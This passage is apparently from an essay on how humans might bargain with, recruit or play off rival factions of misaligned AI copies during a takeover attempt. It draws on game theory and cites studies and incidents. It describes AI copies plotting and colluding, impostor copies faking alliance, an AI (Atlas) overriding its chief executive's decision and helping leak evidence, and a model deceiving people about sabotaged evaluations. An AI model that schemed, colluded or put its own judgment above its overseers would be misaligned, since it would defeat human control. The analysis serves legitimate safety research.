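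In one experiment, a model accepted an offer and people paid what they had promised. This is somewhat encouraging, because later models now have at least one honest example to read about. We can learn little from it about a faction with secrets to sell, because the model was not asked to betray anything. The experiment also suggests that people may guess wrong about what AIs want. Some might care more about being listened to than about money.

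The form of payment can create bad incentives. Transformer points out that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Finnveden proposes that companies promise to repay any AI that helps people at its own expense, generously enough that it doesn't regret helping. This would cover a copy that reports a plot first and has no time to negotiate. But it would reward bad character, because a ruthless AI that wants paperclips would have to receive far more than a decent one that wants staples and was already reluctant to hurt anyone.

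### Legal rights as a standing offer

The law could make some human offers more credible than private promises can. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the present situation as a game in which AIs and people can each attack the other side or leave it alone. Each cell of the payoff table lists the AIs' payoff first and people's second.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
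|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and misaligned AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because the side that was attacked couldn't enforce it afterwards. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, so people would have a growing reason to withdraw it.

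They propose instead giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the sale. Each trade is small enough for a court to handle and leaves both sides better off, so peace becomes more valuable as trades accumulate. In the table, if trade added more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack would still be stable, because a side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Each side would therefore also need some confidence that the other wanted peace.

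These rights would let a losing faction enforce a bargain without having to trust the company. But it would need them before the split, because a faction with a week to decide can't wait for a legislature. A court would also have to work out which of a thousand identical copies owned the money. Signatures like those OpenAI's agents adopted could help with that.

Salib himself has doubts about paying AIs to confess. He told Transformer that an AI that confesses gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use, and so loses its chance to do anything else it cares about. That is a serious loss for a model that could otherwise expect years of work. It matters less to the 400, who expect the 600 to retrain them anyway, and the company could reduce it by promising to keep an unchanged copy of them.

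### Why threats are weaker

People can shut the servers down, but Salib and Goldstein explain why threatening to do so would add little. A misaligned AI already expects its developers to switch it off or retrain it if they can, so the threat gives it no new reason to behave. The 400 expect 10 from fighting and nothing if they lose, and a threat to delete them if they lose changes neither figure. An offer of 20 changes what they would get by cooperating.

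A threat also depends on a promise. "Help us or we will delete you" gives the 400 a reason to help only if they believe the company won't delete them after they help. If a faction doesn't believe the company's promise to reward it, it may not believe a promise to spare it either.

Penalties start to work when an AI has something to lose. That is why *Beyond Control*, a summary of the case for AI rights, treats property as the basis for regulating AIs. Suppose the 400 already owned something worth 15 to them and would lose it if they fought and failed. Fighting would then mean giving up 15 for a gamble worth 10, so even a risk-neutral faction would stay out.

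Finnveden also has moral reasons for opposing threats. He accepts that companies will do things their AIs dislike, such as training them in new skills, but thinks a company should never do something because an AI would dislike it. The company's power to switch machines off is more useful as a way to protect the 400 from the 600 than as a threat, and the 400 could check for themselves that messages from the 600 had stopped.

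## Partly aligned copies as human allies

The 400 copies would help people in exchange for something they want. Other copies might help without getting anything in return because they already give some weight to human interests or authority. Such a copy is partly aligned if that weight is real but too small, or too narrow, for anyone to trust it with full control. How it would help people, and when it would stop, depends on what it gives weight to.

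### What kind of ally

| What the copy gives weight to | What people could rely on it for | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| People's welfare | Refusing to carry out plans that hurt people, and perhaps warning of them | When its other aims stand to gain more than people would lose, or when it thinks it knows better than people what is good for them |
| A rule, such as never deceiving its operators | True answers to direct questions | When nobody asks, or when it finds a reading of the rule that allows silence |
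| Human authority | Standing down, handing over records and accepting retraining when told to | When somebody forges an order, or when it decides that the people in charge have no right to give one |
| Nothing human, but it fears the other faction more | Fighting the other faction | When that faction loses or makes a better offer |

A copy that merely prefers humans to the other faction may behave like an ally for a while, but it is not partly aligned. The Soviet Union fought Germany alongside Britain and the United States, and was in conflict with both almost as soon as Germany had lost.

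A copy that cares about people might still join a takeover if its hidden aim would gain enough. Suppose a copy puts 80% of its weight on a hidden aim and 20% on people's welfare, and a takeover would raise the hidden aim from 0 to 50 while cutting people's welfare from 100 to 0. The copy would gain 0.8 × 50 = 40 and lose 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it would join. It would side with people only if the takeover would raise the hidden aim to less than 25.

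A copy might follow a rule without exception and still do little to help people. For example, a copy that never lies to its operators could write code for the plot as long as nobody asked what the code was for. But the company could ask all thousand copies in an afternoon, and one truthful answer might be enough to expose the plot.

A copy that accepts human authority would be the most useful ally, because staff would not have to persuade it or guess what it wanted. It may also be the hardest to keep. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI willing to let people correct it must accept a kind of injury to its own ability to steer events. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable.

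A model can care about people and still disregard their decisions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions included being honest and doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in the safety tests of a model the company was about to release. It raised this with the team and then emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him that it respected his right to decide. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, coached her on whistleblowing and helped her leak it.

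Atlas put people's safety above the chief executive's authority, and its message to him was misleading at best. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, said this was an AI out of control even if its motives were ethical. Maury Shenk, who runs an alignment company, cautioned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The instruction to do the right thing even when it was hard does look like a strong push toward what Atlas did. Even so, people who recruited a copy like Atlas could expect it to work against a dangerous plot, but not to stop when they told it to.

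### The same model on different runs

Nobody has found the kind of hidden plot that might contain partly aligned copies, but such copies could arise in several ways. Retraining might weaken the hidden aim in some copies, as with the 200 copies in the earlier example. A copy's prompt or memories might bring out habits it learned in the developers' safety training. Chance could also produce partly aligned copies, because one early sentence can change the conclusion a model reaches.

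Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, measured how much a model's behavior can vary by chance. They asked Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that 73% of its revenue came from a government security agency, which used the product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email. In the others, it refused the task or polished the pitch without mentioning the surveillance. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which runs counted as disclosure.

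Aditya and Gerson then changed one or more details at a time to find out why Kimi disclosed.

| Version of the task | Runs in which Kimi disclosed |
|---|---|
| Original, sent to investors | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |
| Sent to the board | 88% |
| Sent to a reporter | 29% |
| Sent to a regulator | 23% |
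| Sent to landlords | 11% |

Ethical concern was the largest single cause, but Kimi mostly warned those with money at stake, and rarely those who could have acted on the ethical problem. Anyone looking for an ally should therefore be careful about calling this behaviour concern for people. If the pattern carried over to a plot among copies, a copy might warn the company's directors, who would lose from the plot, more readily than a government inspector.

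In one run, Kimi reasoned that the company's human leaders, not an AI, should decide what counts as a material disclosure, so it stayed silent. In another run, with the same weights and the same task, it disclosed after reasoning that helping to fund human rights abuses would be wrong.

A 65% rate means that each run had about a 65% chance of ending in disclosure. The same copy might act differently if it started again, so the rate does not divide 1,000 copies into 650 whistleblowers and 350 others. To study this kind of variation, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) runs one fixed model repeatedly on the same task and divides its error into bias, which all the runs share, and variance, which differs between runs. Error-incoherence is the proportion of the error that comes from variance.

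The classical version of this division, which uses squared errors, is easy to apply to Kimi if every run without disclosure counts as an error:

- Bias² = (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225
- Variance = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275
- Total error = 0.35, of which variance makes up 65%

If variance makes up most of the error, asking more copies will soon turn up one that behaves differently, but if the error is all bias, every copy will do the same thing. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed in the same test, so its error was all bias, and running more copies of it would not have produced a whistleblower.

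A copy that sides with humans because of a lucky run is of little use as an ally unless it keeps siding with them. Aditya and Gerson found one hint of how that might happen. In another test, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived people about sabotaged evaluations to be consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it. None of the other models they studied behaved this way, but if others did, a copy that had helped people once, and remembered doing so, might go on helping. A copy that had once gone along with the plot might also go on doing that.

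Instructions also change how often models report wrongdoing. *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a benchmark that gives models evidence of wrongdoing and the tools to contact the authorities or the media. The programmer Theo Browne built it after Anthropic reported that Claude 4 might do this if told to take the initiative. Willison quotes a 77.8% rate of contacting the government in a scenario where the model was told to act boldly and had access to email and logs. This is mildly encouraging for a company that wants informers, since it writes the instructions, but it would lose that advantage if another faction learned to rewrite them.

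Models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested. A reader of *From 8B to frontier*, a post about an experiment on blackmail and other harmful acts, suggested that this was why Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 misbehaved so rarely. Sonnet's reasoning had correctly identified the scenario as a test. Kimi also sometimes noticed that its task looked artificial, but it disclosed about as often in those runs as in others.

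A larger gap between these experiments and a split is that Kimi and Atlas disclosed the wrongdoing of people, while an ally inside a plot would have to disclose that of its own copies. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, and that people should protect this and perhaps require it. It uses Jubb's definition, under which a whistleblower has privileged access to an organisation's information and discloses its wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. A copy that told staff about a plot would fit the definition if the plotters count as the organisation. The only large record of copies that had such an opportunity is from the July attack on Hugging Face, and none of those agents told a human.

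### Human interests as common ground

Besides informing, partly aligned AIs might form a coalition of their own. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the post that compares AIs to rival colonial powers, argued that they would. The commenter reasoned that misaligned AIs with random goals share only a wish for power, while partly aligned AIs have different goals but could unite around some shared concern for humanity. The hostile AIs might then form an opposing coalition, which would fall apart if it won. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

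The comment gives no numbers, but an example shows why a small shared concern could matter so much. Suppose five AIs together control 100 units of resources, and each puts 20% of its weight on people's welfare and 80% on an aim that none of the others shares.

- If they divide the resources equally, each has 20 units for its own aim and gets 0.8 × 20 = 16.
- If they spend everything on people, each gets 0.2 × 100 = 20.

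All five prefer an arrangement in which each spends everything on people, even though each cares four times as much about something else. They do so because every AI values what the others spend on people but not what they spend on their own aims. If w is the weight each AI puts on people and n is the number of AIs, they prefer this arrangement when n is greater than (1 − w)/w. That requires more than 4 AIs at a weight of 20% and more than 19 at 5%. A new member also adds resources to the common purpose, whereas a new member of a hostile coalition will want a share of what the coalition wins.

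Each AI would gain by cheating on this arrangement. If four spend their 20 units on people and the fifth keeps its own, the fifth gets 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, compared with 20 for keeping its word. They would therefore need a way to check on each other, such as reading each other's code. They would also have to agree about what is good for people. One might want people safe and closely supervised, another might want them free to make mistakes, and a hostile faction could offer its support to either.

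The argument applies to AIs whose other aims differ, such as successors from separate training runs. It could also apply to copies that each want their own run to continue, as long as they also care about people. It fails for copies that still share a hidden aim. If fifty copies each put 80% of their weight on covering the Sahara in solar panels and 20% on people, the panels are their common ground, because spending everything on panels is worth 80 to each copy, compared with 20 for spending everything on people. The other 950 copies want the panels too. So partly aligned copies of one model might naturally ally with the plotters, unless retraining or something else had changed their other aims.

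The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. The commenter thought democracy united the Allies, but they included the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. A common enemy held that coalition together, and a coalition of partly aligned AIs held together in the same way would be no more lasting.

### Few, scattered and open to offers

Suppose 50 of the thousand copies are partly aligned and the other 950 are hostile. The 50 might not know about each other. If one of them confided in another copy at random, the chance of picking one of the other 49 would be 49/999, or about 5%. If it confided in three copies, the chance that all three were partly aligned would be about one in 9,000. Any mistake would expose it to the hostile copies, which could then retrain it, so a sensible copy would keep quiet. From the outside, it would look the same as the other 950.

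People could help with this just by being easy to reach. Each of the 50 could approach the staff without first finding any of the others, and contacting a human would be safer than contacting another copy. This would work only if the hostile copies could not read the messages, which would be hard to guarantee if they were running the company's computers.

The hostile copies might also win the others over. During the July attack, one agent overcame its doubts partly because its peers were already taking part. The 50 would hear from the majority constantly but only occasionally from people. Some of what the majority told them would be true, for instance that people had lied to copies in tests or might retrain them.

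The majority could offer the partly aligned copies a share in a successor's values. Suppose the thousand copies agreed to build a successor that gave every copy's values equal weight. If the 50 partly aligned copies each put 20% of their weight on people, then people would get 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the successor's concern. The 50 might accept this, since the successor would also pursue the hidden aim they share with the others. They would have given up human control for a small guarantee, perhaps sincerely believing that they had protected people. Whether they were right would depend on how an AI that puts 1% of its weight on people, or far less, would treat them.

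### Would a slight concern save people?

Soares and Paul Christiano have debated this at length. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because they might build another superintelligence that threatened it. He thinks getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

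Christiano replied that an AI would give up extremely little by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mainly by letting it develop about a month sooner. A trillionth of humanity's income is around $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on preserving the environment, on characters in fiction and on gods they are fairly sure do not exist. So even a very faint concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them. He still estimated around a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

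Much of the dispute is about how to reason about AI from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Christiano points out that humans give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, although evolution was not aimed at making them kind. AI models learn by imitating people, and training rewards them for at least seeming kind, so he sees no reason to expect a million times less kindness from them. He found one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas training continues as an AI becomes smarter and might remove any kindness that lowered its scores.

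Soares objects that "caring about people" covers many things, and that most of them would go badly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives examples. An AI might grant every human wish, including somebody's wish for everyone to die. It might alter people to suit its tastes, much as conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could. It might decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

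Christiano answered that this makes kindness sound harder than it is. People who want to help a weaker creature and find that it hates their help will usually try something else, or leave it alone. Soares moved slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep humans and change them to suit itself. They did not settle how an AI's faint concern would develop as its power grew, and no current experiment can test that.

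Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, gives rough estimates of whether AIs would keep people alive after a takeover. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would be at least slightly motivated to do so, and a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. He also counts the people who would die in the fighting or because killing them made a takeover easier. Overall, he expects about half of all living people to die if AIs take over, and he puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

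Others draw different conclusions from the same considerations. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave AIs at most a 10% to 15% chance of caring even a little. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let industry kill them.

A copy might care enough about people to spare them after a takeover, but far too little to become their ally beforehand. Suppose concern for people makes up a millionth of what a copy values. Once its side had won, it would spare them if doing so took only a billionth of its resources. But if coming forward now cut the chance of achieving its main aim by ten percentage points, the loss would be a hundred million times as large, and it would stay silent. To become an ally, a copy must care enough about people to accept a substantial loss to its main aim, or have a main aim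 that the plot does little to advance.

Slight concern for humans would also protect them least if the copies fought each other. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI in a close race would risk losing if it slowed down for anyone. Redwood makes the same exception for AIs that are in an industrial race and can't coordinate.

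### Forty-five friends among 140 volunteers

Suppose the company sets up a safe channel and asks for help. Of the 50 partly aligned copies, 45 come forward. Of the 950 hostile copies, 95 also come forward, pretending to be friendly. The staff now have 140 volunteers, of whom 32% are genuine.

Volunteering is some evidence that a copy is an ally. A copy picked at random had a 5% chance of being an ally, and allies were nine times as likely to volunteer as hostile copies. But hostile copies outnumbered allies 19 to 1, so most volunteers are still impostors. Assuming 45 genuine volunteers is also generous, given how few agents even considered contacting a human in July.

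The hostile copies would probably decide together how many impostors to send. If they sent only 19, 70% of the volunteers would be genuine. If they sent 475, the share would be 9%. If they sent 855, they would be volunteering at the same rate as the genuine copies, so the share would be back at 5% and the staff would have learned nothing from the request. They might send fewer because each extra impostor adds to the risk of a mistake, or because people would be suspicious if nearly all the copies claimed to be the rare exception.

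To separate the two groups, people need a signal that genuine copies can afford and impostors can't.

| Signal | What it costs a genuine copy | What it costs an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining its motives | Nothing | Nothing |
| Doing ordinary work well | Nothing | A delay |
| Reporting a minor security flaw | Little | Little, if the plotters have others |
| Offering to let staff shut it down | Its own run | Its own run, while the others carry on |
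| Revealing how the plotters communicate, or where escaped copies run | Little, unless it shares their aim | Much of the plot's chance of success |
| Helping to retrain or shut down the other 950 | Little, unless it shares their aim | Nearly everything |

A copy's explanations of its own motives would be almost worthless. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi endorsed many motives at once, and that the motive it cited most was not the one with the largest effect on its behavior. If even a model with no known reason to lie explains its motives poorly, a fluent confession from a hostile copy should not count for much.

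An offer to be shut down is less convincing from a copy than from a person, who would be giving up their life. A copy with an aim beyond itself loses little if 949 others carry on. Some of the agents in July ruined their own runs to get information for the rest. The offer would separate the groups only if the hostile copies cared mainly about their own runs, and copies like that would be unlikely to keep a plot together.

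A good signal therefore has to hurt the hostile group, not just the copy that sends it. Suppose the staff ask all 140 volunteers for information that would seriously damage the plot. Of the 45 genuine copies, 36 provide it and 9 know nothing useful. Of the 95 impostors, only 2 provide it, perhaps because they misjudge its value. Now 36 of the 38 informants, about 95%, are genuine.

This depends on the genuine copies having something to reveal. Cautious plotters would tell each member as little as possible, and would tell the least to copies they suspected of sympathy for people. If only 9 of the 45 genuine copies had anything to reveal, the informants would be those 9 and 2 impostors, so 82% would be genuine. The staff would have turned away 36 real allies along with 93 impostors, with no way to tell them apart.

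The access people give a volunteer in return also matters. Suppose the plot has a 10% chance of success, and giving up one secret would reduce it to 6%. A hostile faction would sacrifice the secret if the trust it gained led to access that raised the chance to 15%, but not if the access raised it only to 8%. So the staff should never give a volunteer access that would help the plot more than losing the secret hurt it. This rule is hard to apply because the plotters know how much the secret mattered, while the staff have to guess. For example, if the staff raid a hidden server that a volunteer revealed, they can confirm that it existed but not that it was the only one.

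Comparing the volunteers' accounts might help a little. The 45 can give matching accounts without planning because they are telling the truth, while the 95 need a lie that holds up across separate interviews. But copies that think alike may independently come up with the same lie, so agreement among the volunteers would be weaker evidence than agreement among human witnesses.

People can use information they can check without knowing whether the copy that reported it is genuine. A security flaw is worth repairing whoever reports it, and an impostor that reports one to earn trust still gives up a flaw it could have exploited. Whether an ally is genuine matters when people want to give it a powerful job, such as training the next model. If the staff picked five of the original 140 volunteers for that work, the chance that all five were genuine would be about 0.3%.

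## Whether humans could play factions off against each other

Suppose the company's staff cannot defeat either the 400 copies or the 600, and cannot be sure which volunteers are real allies. They might still do well if each faction wanted their help against the other. They could demand large concessions in return, or keep the two factions occupied with each other until the company found a way to shut both down. Weak parties have sometimes gained a great deal from quarrels between stronger ones, but only under conditions that clever factions would try to remove.

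### The third who benefits

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the German sociologist Georg Simmel called someone in this position the *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits from a quarrel between two others. Sometimes the third does nothing, and gains because the rivals use against each other the strength they would have used against him. Sometimes one rival does him a favour to spite the other. Simmel thought, for example, that the first English laws protecting workers came partly from Tory spite against Liberal factory owners. The third usually gains most when both rivals want his support and he can set the terms for giving it.

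He only needs enough strength to tip the balance, so a tiny party can make harsh demands of two large ones that are almost equal. Suppose three parties hold 45%, 40% and 15% of the seats in a parliament. Any two of them make a majority and none has one alone, so the party with 15% has as much voting power as the party with 45%. If the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, the largest party wins every vote by itself and the smallest has no voting power, although it has as many seats as before.

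The sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of such groups of three in 1956. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates its assumptions that each member wants to control the others, would rather control two than one, and can add an ally's strength to its own. With strengths of 45, 40 and 15, Caplow expected the weakest member to be in any alliance that formed. The member with 40 has no reason to join the one with 45, which would dominate it. If it joins the weakest instead, it leads an alliance stronger than the member with 45. Caplow's assumptions did not settle which of the other two the weakest would choose. With strengths of 55, 30 and 15, he expected no alliance, because the strongest member doesn't need one.

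If strength works like votes, people can decide which faction wins as long as their strength is greater than the gap between the factions. They could quickly lose that ability even if their own strength stayed the same. Suppose the factions start at 45 and 40, people stay at 15, and both factions double in strength every month. After two months the gap is 20, and people can no longer decide the outcome.

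| Month | Larger faction | Smaller faction | Gap | People | Can people tip the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 180 | 160 | 20 | 15 | No |

The factions are as evenly matched in month two as they were at the start, but people no longer affect the result. To stay decisive, people would have to grow as fast as the factions or control something, such as the power supply, that becomes more valuable to a faction as the faction grows.

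### A three-way duel

A puzzle from ICTS, a research institute in India, adds the danger of being attacked, which votes leave out. Three players with paintball guns take turns firing one shot each until only one has not been hit. The weak player fires first and hits one time in three. The middling player fires second and hits two times in three. The sharpshooter fires third and never misses.

The weak player's best move is to miss on purpose. The middling player must then fire at the sharpshooter, who would otherwise hit him on the next turn.

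- Two times in three, the middling player hits. The weak player now has the first shot in a duel between two. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives the chance that the player who starts such a duel wins it as x / (x + y − xy), where x is that player's hit rate and y the opponent's. With rates of 1/3 and 2/3, this is 3/7.
- One time in three, the middling player misses. The sharpshooter then hits the middling player, who is the more dangerous opponent, and the weak player has one shot, which succeeds with probability 1/3.

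The weak player's chance of surviving is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%. Firing at the sharpshooter would give about 31%, and firing at the middling player about 26%.

Now suppose the two stronger players agree to get rid of the weak player before they fight each other. Missing on purpose is fatal, because the sharpshooter will hit the weak player even if the middling player doesn't. The weak player's best option is to fire at the sharpshooter, which succeeds one time in three. If it does, the middling player has the next shot, and the weak player survives their duel with probability 1/7. The weak player's overall chance of survival is therefore 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21, or about 5%.

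| Player | Chance of surviving if the weak player misses on purpose | Chance if the stronger two remove the weak player first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 5% |
| Middling | 38% | 43% |
| Sharpshooter | 22% | 52% |

Both stronger players do better with the pact, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Once the weak player has fired and missed, the middling player has a 22% chance of surviving if he keeps his word and a 38% chance if he fires at the sharpshooter, so he will break the promise unless something binds him to it. The weak player's 40% chance of surviving depends on the other two being unable to make binding promises. Ferguson states a similar assumption, that the rules disallow coalitions, when he analyzes another version of the game in which chance decides who fires next.

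The weak player also needs the first shot at whoever survives. For people, the equivalent would be the ability to switch off the winning faction before it turned on them. If they had lost that ability, a long fight between the factions would only postpone their defeat.

### What the strategy assumes

The case for playing factions off against each other rests on four premises:

1. The factions cannot settle with each other.
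2. Each of them needs something that people can give or withhold.
3. People can move their help from one faction to the other.
4. People can tell which faction is winning.

If all four premises hold, people can always help whichever side is behind, so neither side wins and both have to keep offering people better terms. Each premise is less likely to hold when the factions are more capable than people.

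Whether the factions can settle depends mostly on commitment, as the duel shows. If they could verify each other's promises, perhaps by reading each other's code as Yudkowsky expects of advanced AIs, they could make the pact that the paintball players cannot. A simpler agreement might also be enough. Simmel described English shipbuilders and carpenters who went on strike over which trade had the right to do a job. Their employers profited because they could threaten to give each trade's work to the other. The proposed remedy was a fixed wage for each kind of work, whichever trade did it. The trades might still have disliked each other, but employers could no longer have used one to push down the other's pay. In the same way, two hostile factions might agree only that 60% of any new servers go to one and 40% to the other. The staff could then no longer make them bid against each other for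 servers.

The second premise fails when a faction no longer needs what people hold, and it may fail for one faction before the other. If the 600 have escaped to machines elsewhere and the 400 have not, only the 400 still need the company. The staff can help the 400, but they can't threaten to help the 600 instead, because the 600 would not care about their help.

Switching sides is difficult because the staff cannot take back some kinds of help. They can cut off a faction's electricity, but the faction will keep any passwords or descriptions of the other side's defences they gave it. Every switch therefore leaves both factions better equipped than before.

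Playing factions off against each other also conflicts with the advice to make honest offers. A foundation that holds money for an AI is meant to stop the company from changing its mind, but this strategy requires the company to stay free to do so, and both factions would know it. The 400 would be foolish to reveal their secrets to a company that planned to support the 600 next month. People could reduce the conflict by promising only small things that they would deliver whatever happened, such as a stored copy of the faction's weights, and leaving larger help uncommitted. They would then have less to offer for the most dangerous secrets.

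Simmel also described how a ruler facing two opponents can support the stronger until it has ruined the weaker, then turn on the survivor, who is now alone. This strategy would be a serious mistake here, because it works only for someone who can beat the survivor. People who could not should support the weaker faction, since removing it would leave them facing the stronger one without an ally.

Supporting the weaker faction requires knowing which one that is. Suppose the staff review the situation every month and identify the weaker side correctly 90% of the time, and that helping the wrong side once is enough to decide the fight. The chance that they make no mistake is 53% over six months (0.9⁶) and 28% over a year. If they were right 99% of the time, the chance over a year would be 89%.

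Each faction would also have a reason to look weaker than it was, since looking weak would help it get support. Ferguson studied a version of the random-order, three-player duel in which the players choose their own hit rates, one after another. The last to choose picks a rate just under 50%, the lowest of the three, and has the best chance of winning, about 5/12. Because players fire at the most dangerous opponent, it helps to be less dangerous, or at least to seem so. The staff could measure a few things that are hard to fake, such as how much electricity each group of servers uses, but this would tell them little about stolen passwords, hidden backups or planned attacks.

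This last premise would probably fail before the others. It fails once a faction can hide its strength well, whereas the factions would need reliable commitments to settle with each other, and robots and power stations to do without humans. For a while, then, people might have a lot to offer the factions without knowing which one to help. Trying to keep the factions balanced for a long time therefore seems a poor plan. People would do better to use the split once, to get something that stays useful whichever faction is ahead, such as one faction's account of where the other's escaped copies are running.

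### Using a split, widening one and creating one

People who use a split take the factions as they find them, as when the 400 come to the staff with an offer and the staff accept it. People who widen a split make an existing difference larger or keep it from closing. People who create a split cause conflict between copies that would otherwise have agreed.

Several methods of widening a split have historical counterparts. The mildest only aim to stop potential allies from combining. Simmel mentions that the Norman kings of England scattered their vassals' lands, in some cases over 17 to 21 counties, so that nobody could build up a principality. Redwood's suggestion of giving copies several separate memory banks would have a similar effect. If the 400 and the 600 couldn't read each other's notes, they would find it harder to pool their evidence and reconcile.

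Humans could also spread distrust among the copies. The government of Venice offered large rewards to anyone who denounced a suspicious person. People could not know whether a friend was an informer, and Simmel says that public revolts practically stopped. A company could tell all thousand copies that it rewards informers and that some have already come forward, provided that this was true. Even copies that want exactly the same thing might then hesitate to share a plan, because any of them could be one of the strays. But the method would stop working if copies could check each other's intentions, and it wouldn't give informers a lasting reason to side with people.

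Jealousy looks less promising. After a conquest, the Incas would divide a people in half and give each half its own chief, one ranked slightly above the other. The small difference made them rivals, whereas equal chiefs might have shared command and a much lower-ranked chief would have obeyed. Simmel noted that this method needs people who have property or status to be jealous about. A copy that wanted the Sahara covered in solar panels would hardly resent a junior title, but copies that wanted to keep running might compete fiercely over a few extra hours of running time.

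The most deliberate way to create a split is for the company to train its models differently, so that they end up with different aims. Redwood's post on deals with early schemers raises the possibility of changing the training data between models. This works by making an older misaligned model doubt that a newer one would reward it for its silence, so the models don't need to fight.

The deal described earlier shows how much this might matter. Helping people raised the older model's expected share of the future from 1% to 7% and cut the newer model's chance of taking control from 49% to 30%. Let s be the chance that the newer model shares the older one's aims, in which case the older model would value the newer one's victory as much as its own. The older model then expects a share of (1 + 49s)% if it stays silent and (7 + 30s)% if it helps.

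| Chance that the two models share aims | Older model's expected share if silent | Expected share if it helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The older model should help people only if s is below 6/19, or about 32%. Varied training would be useful if it pushed s below that threshold and the older model knew it had. These numbers are invented and the model might not believe the promise, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures.

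The main drawback of varied training is that a company stops reusing a method that worked. Suppose each method has an 80% chance of producing an aligned model. If the company uses one method for four models in a row, and the result is the same every time, there is an 80% chance that all four are aligned and a 20% chance that all four are misaligned in the same way. If it uses four independent methods, the chance that all four are misaligned falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A company should accept that exchange only if its aligned models could catch a misaligned one and it trusts its staff to notice when they have. Different methods may also fail in the same way, for instance by giving every model the goal of a high score.

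Keeping the tactic secret is another problem. Simmel thought that somebody who starts a quarrel does best to guide it from a distance, by "merely invisible threads". But a company writes its models' instructions, chooses their training data and keeps records of both, and later models may read public discussions of the tactic. Copies that discovered the company had set them against each other would share a complaint, which could help reunite them, and would have good reason to distrust the company's offers. Varied training avoids some of this because the company can announce it without making it less effective. It might even work better if the models knew.

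### Which humans, and which AIs

In the scenarios so far, humans are one party facing two AI factions. Matthew Barnett, who has written extensively about how AI may change the economy, doubts that future conflicts will set humans against AIs. He expects AIs to have different values and quarrel with one another, as people do. He thinks a war is about as likely to be between two alliances of AIs and humans as between humans and AIs. An AI that serves North Korea is misaligned only with the people who wish it didn't. Barnett sees wars mostly as a failure of the institutions that keep the peace, and points out that agents with conflicting values can live peacefully under shared laws.

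A critic of this view agreed that rogue AIs would probably look for human allies, but thought misalignment was still part of the problem. If an AI escaped from OpenAI and allied itself with North Korea, it would have done so because its makers had failed to give it the aims they intended. Better technical work could have prevented that, and in principle so could peace between the countries. The critic also suspected that the AIs that had not gone rogue might be misaligned too, and might not care much which side won.

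The argument matters here because people may not act as one third party. If two factions have strengths of 45 and 40 and people have 15, people who act together can make either faction win. But if they are split into groups of 8 and 7 that don't cooperate, the larger faction needs only one group, since 45 + 7 is already a majority, while the smaller faction needs both. Each human group has to worry that the other will make a deal with the larger faction first, so that faction can play the groups off against each other and offer very little. Rival companies and rival governments would be divided like this from the start, as would two engineers who each had the right passwords.

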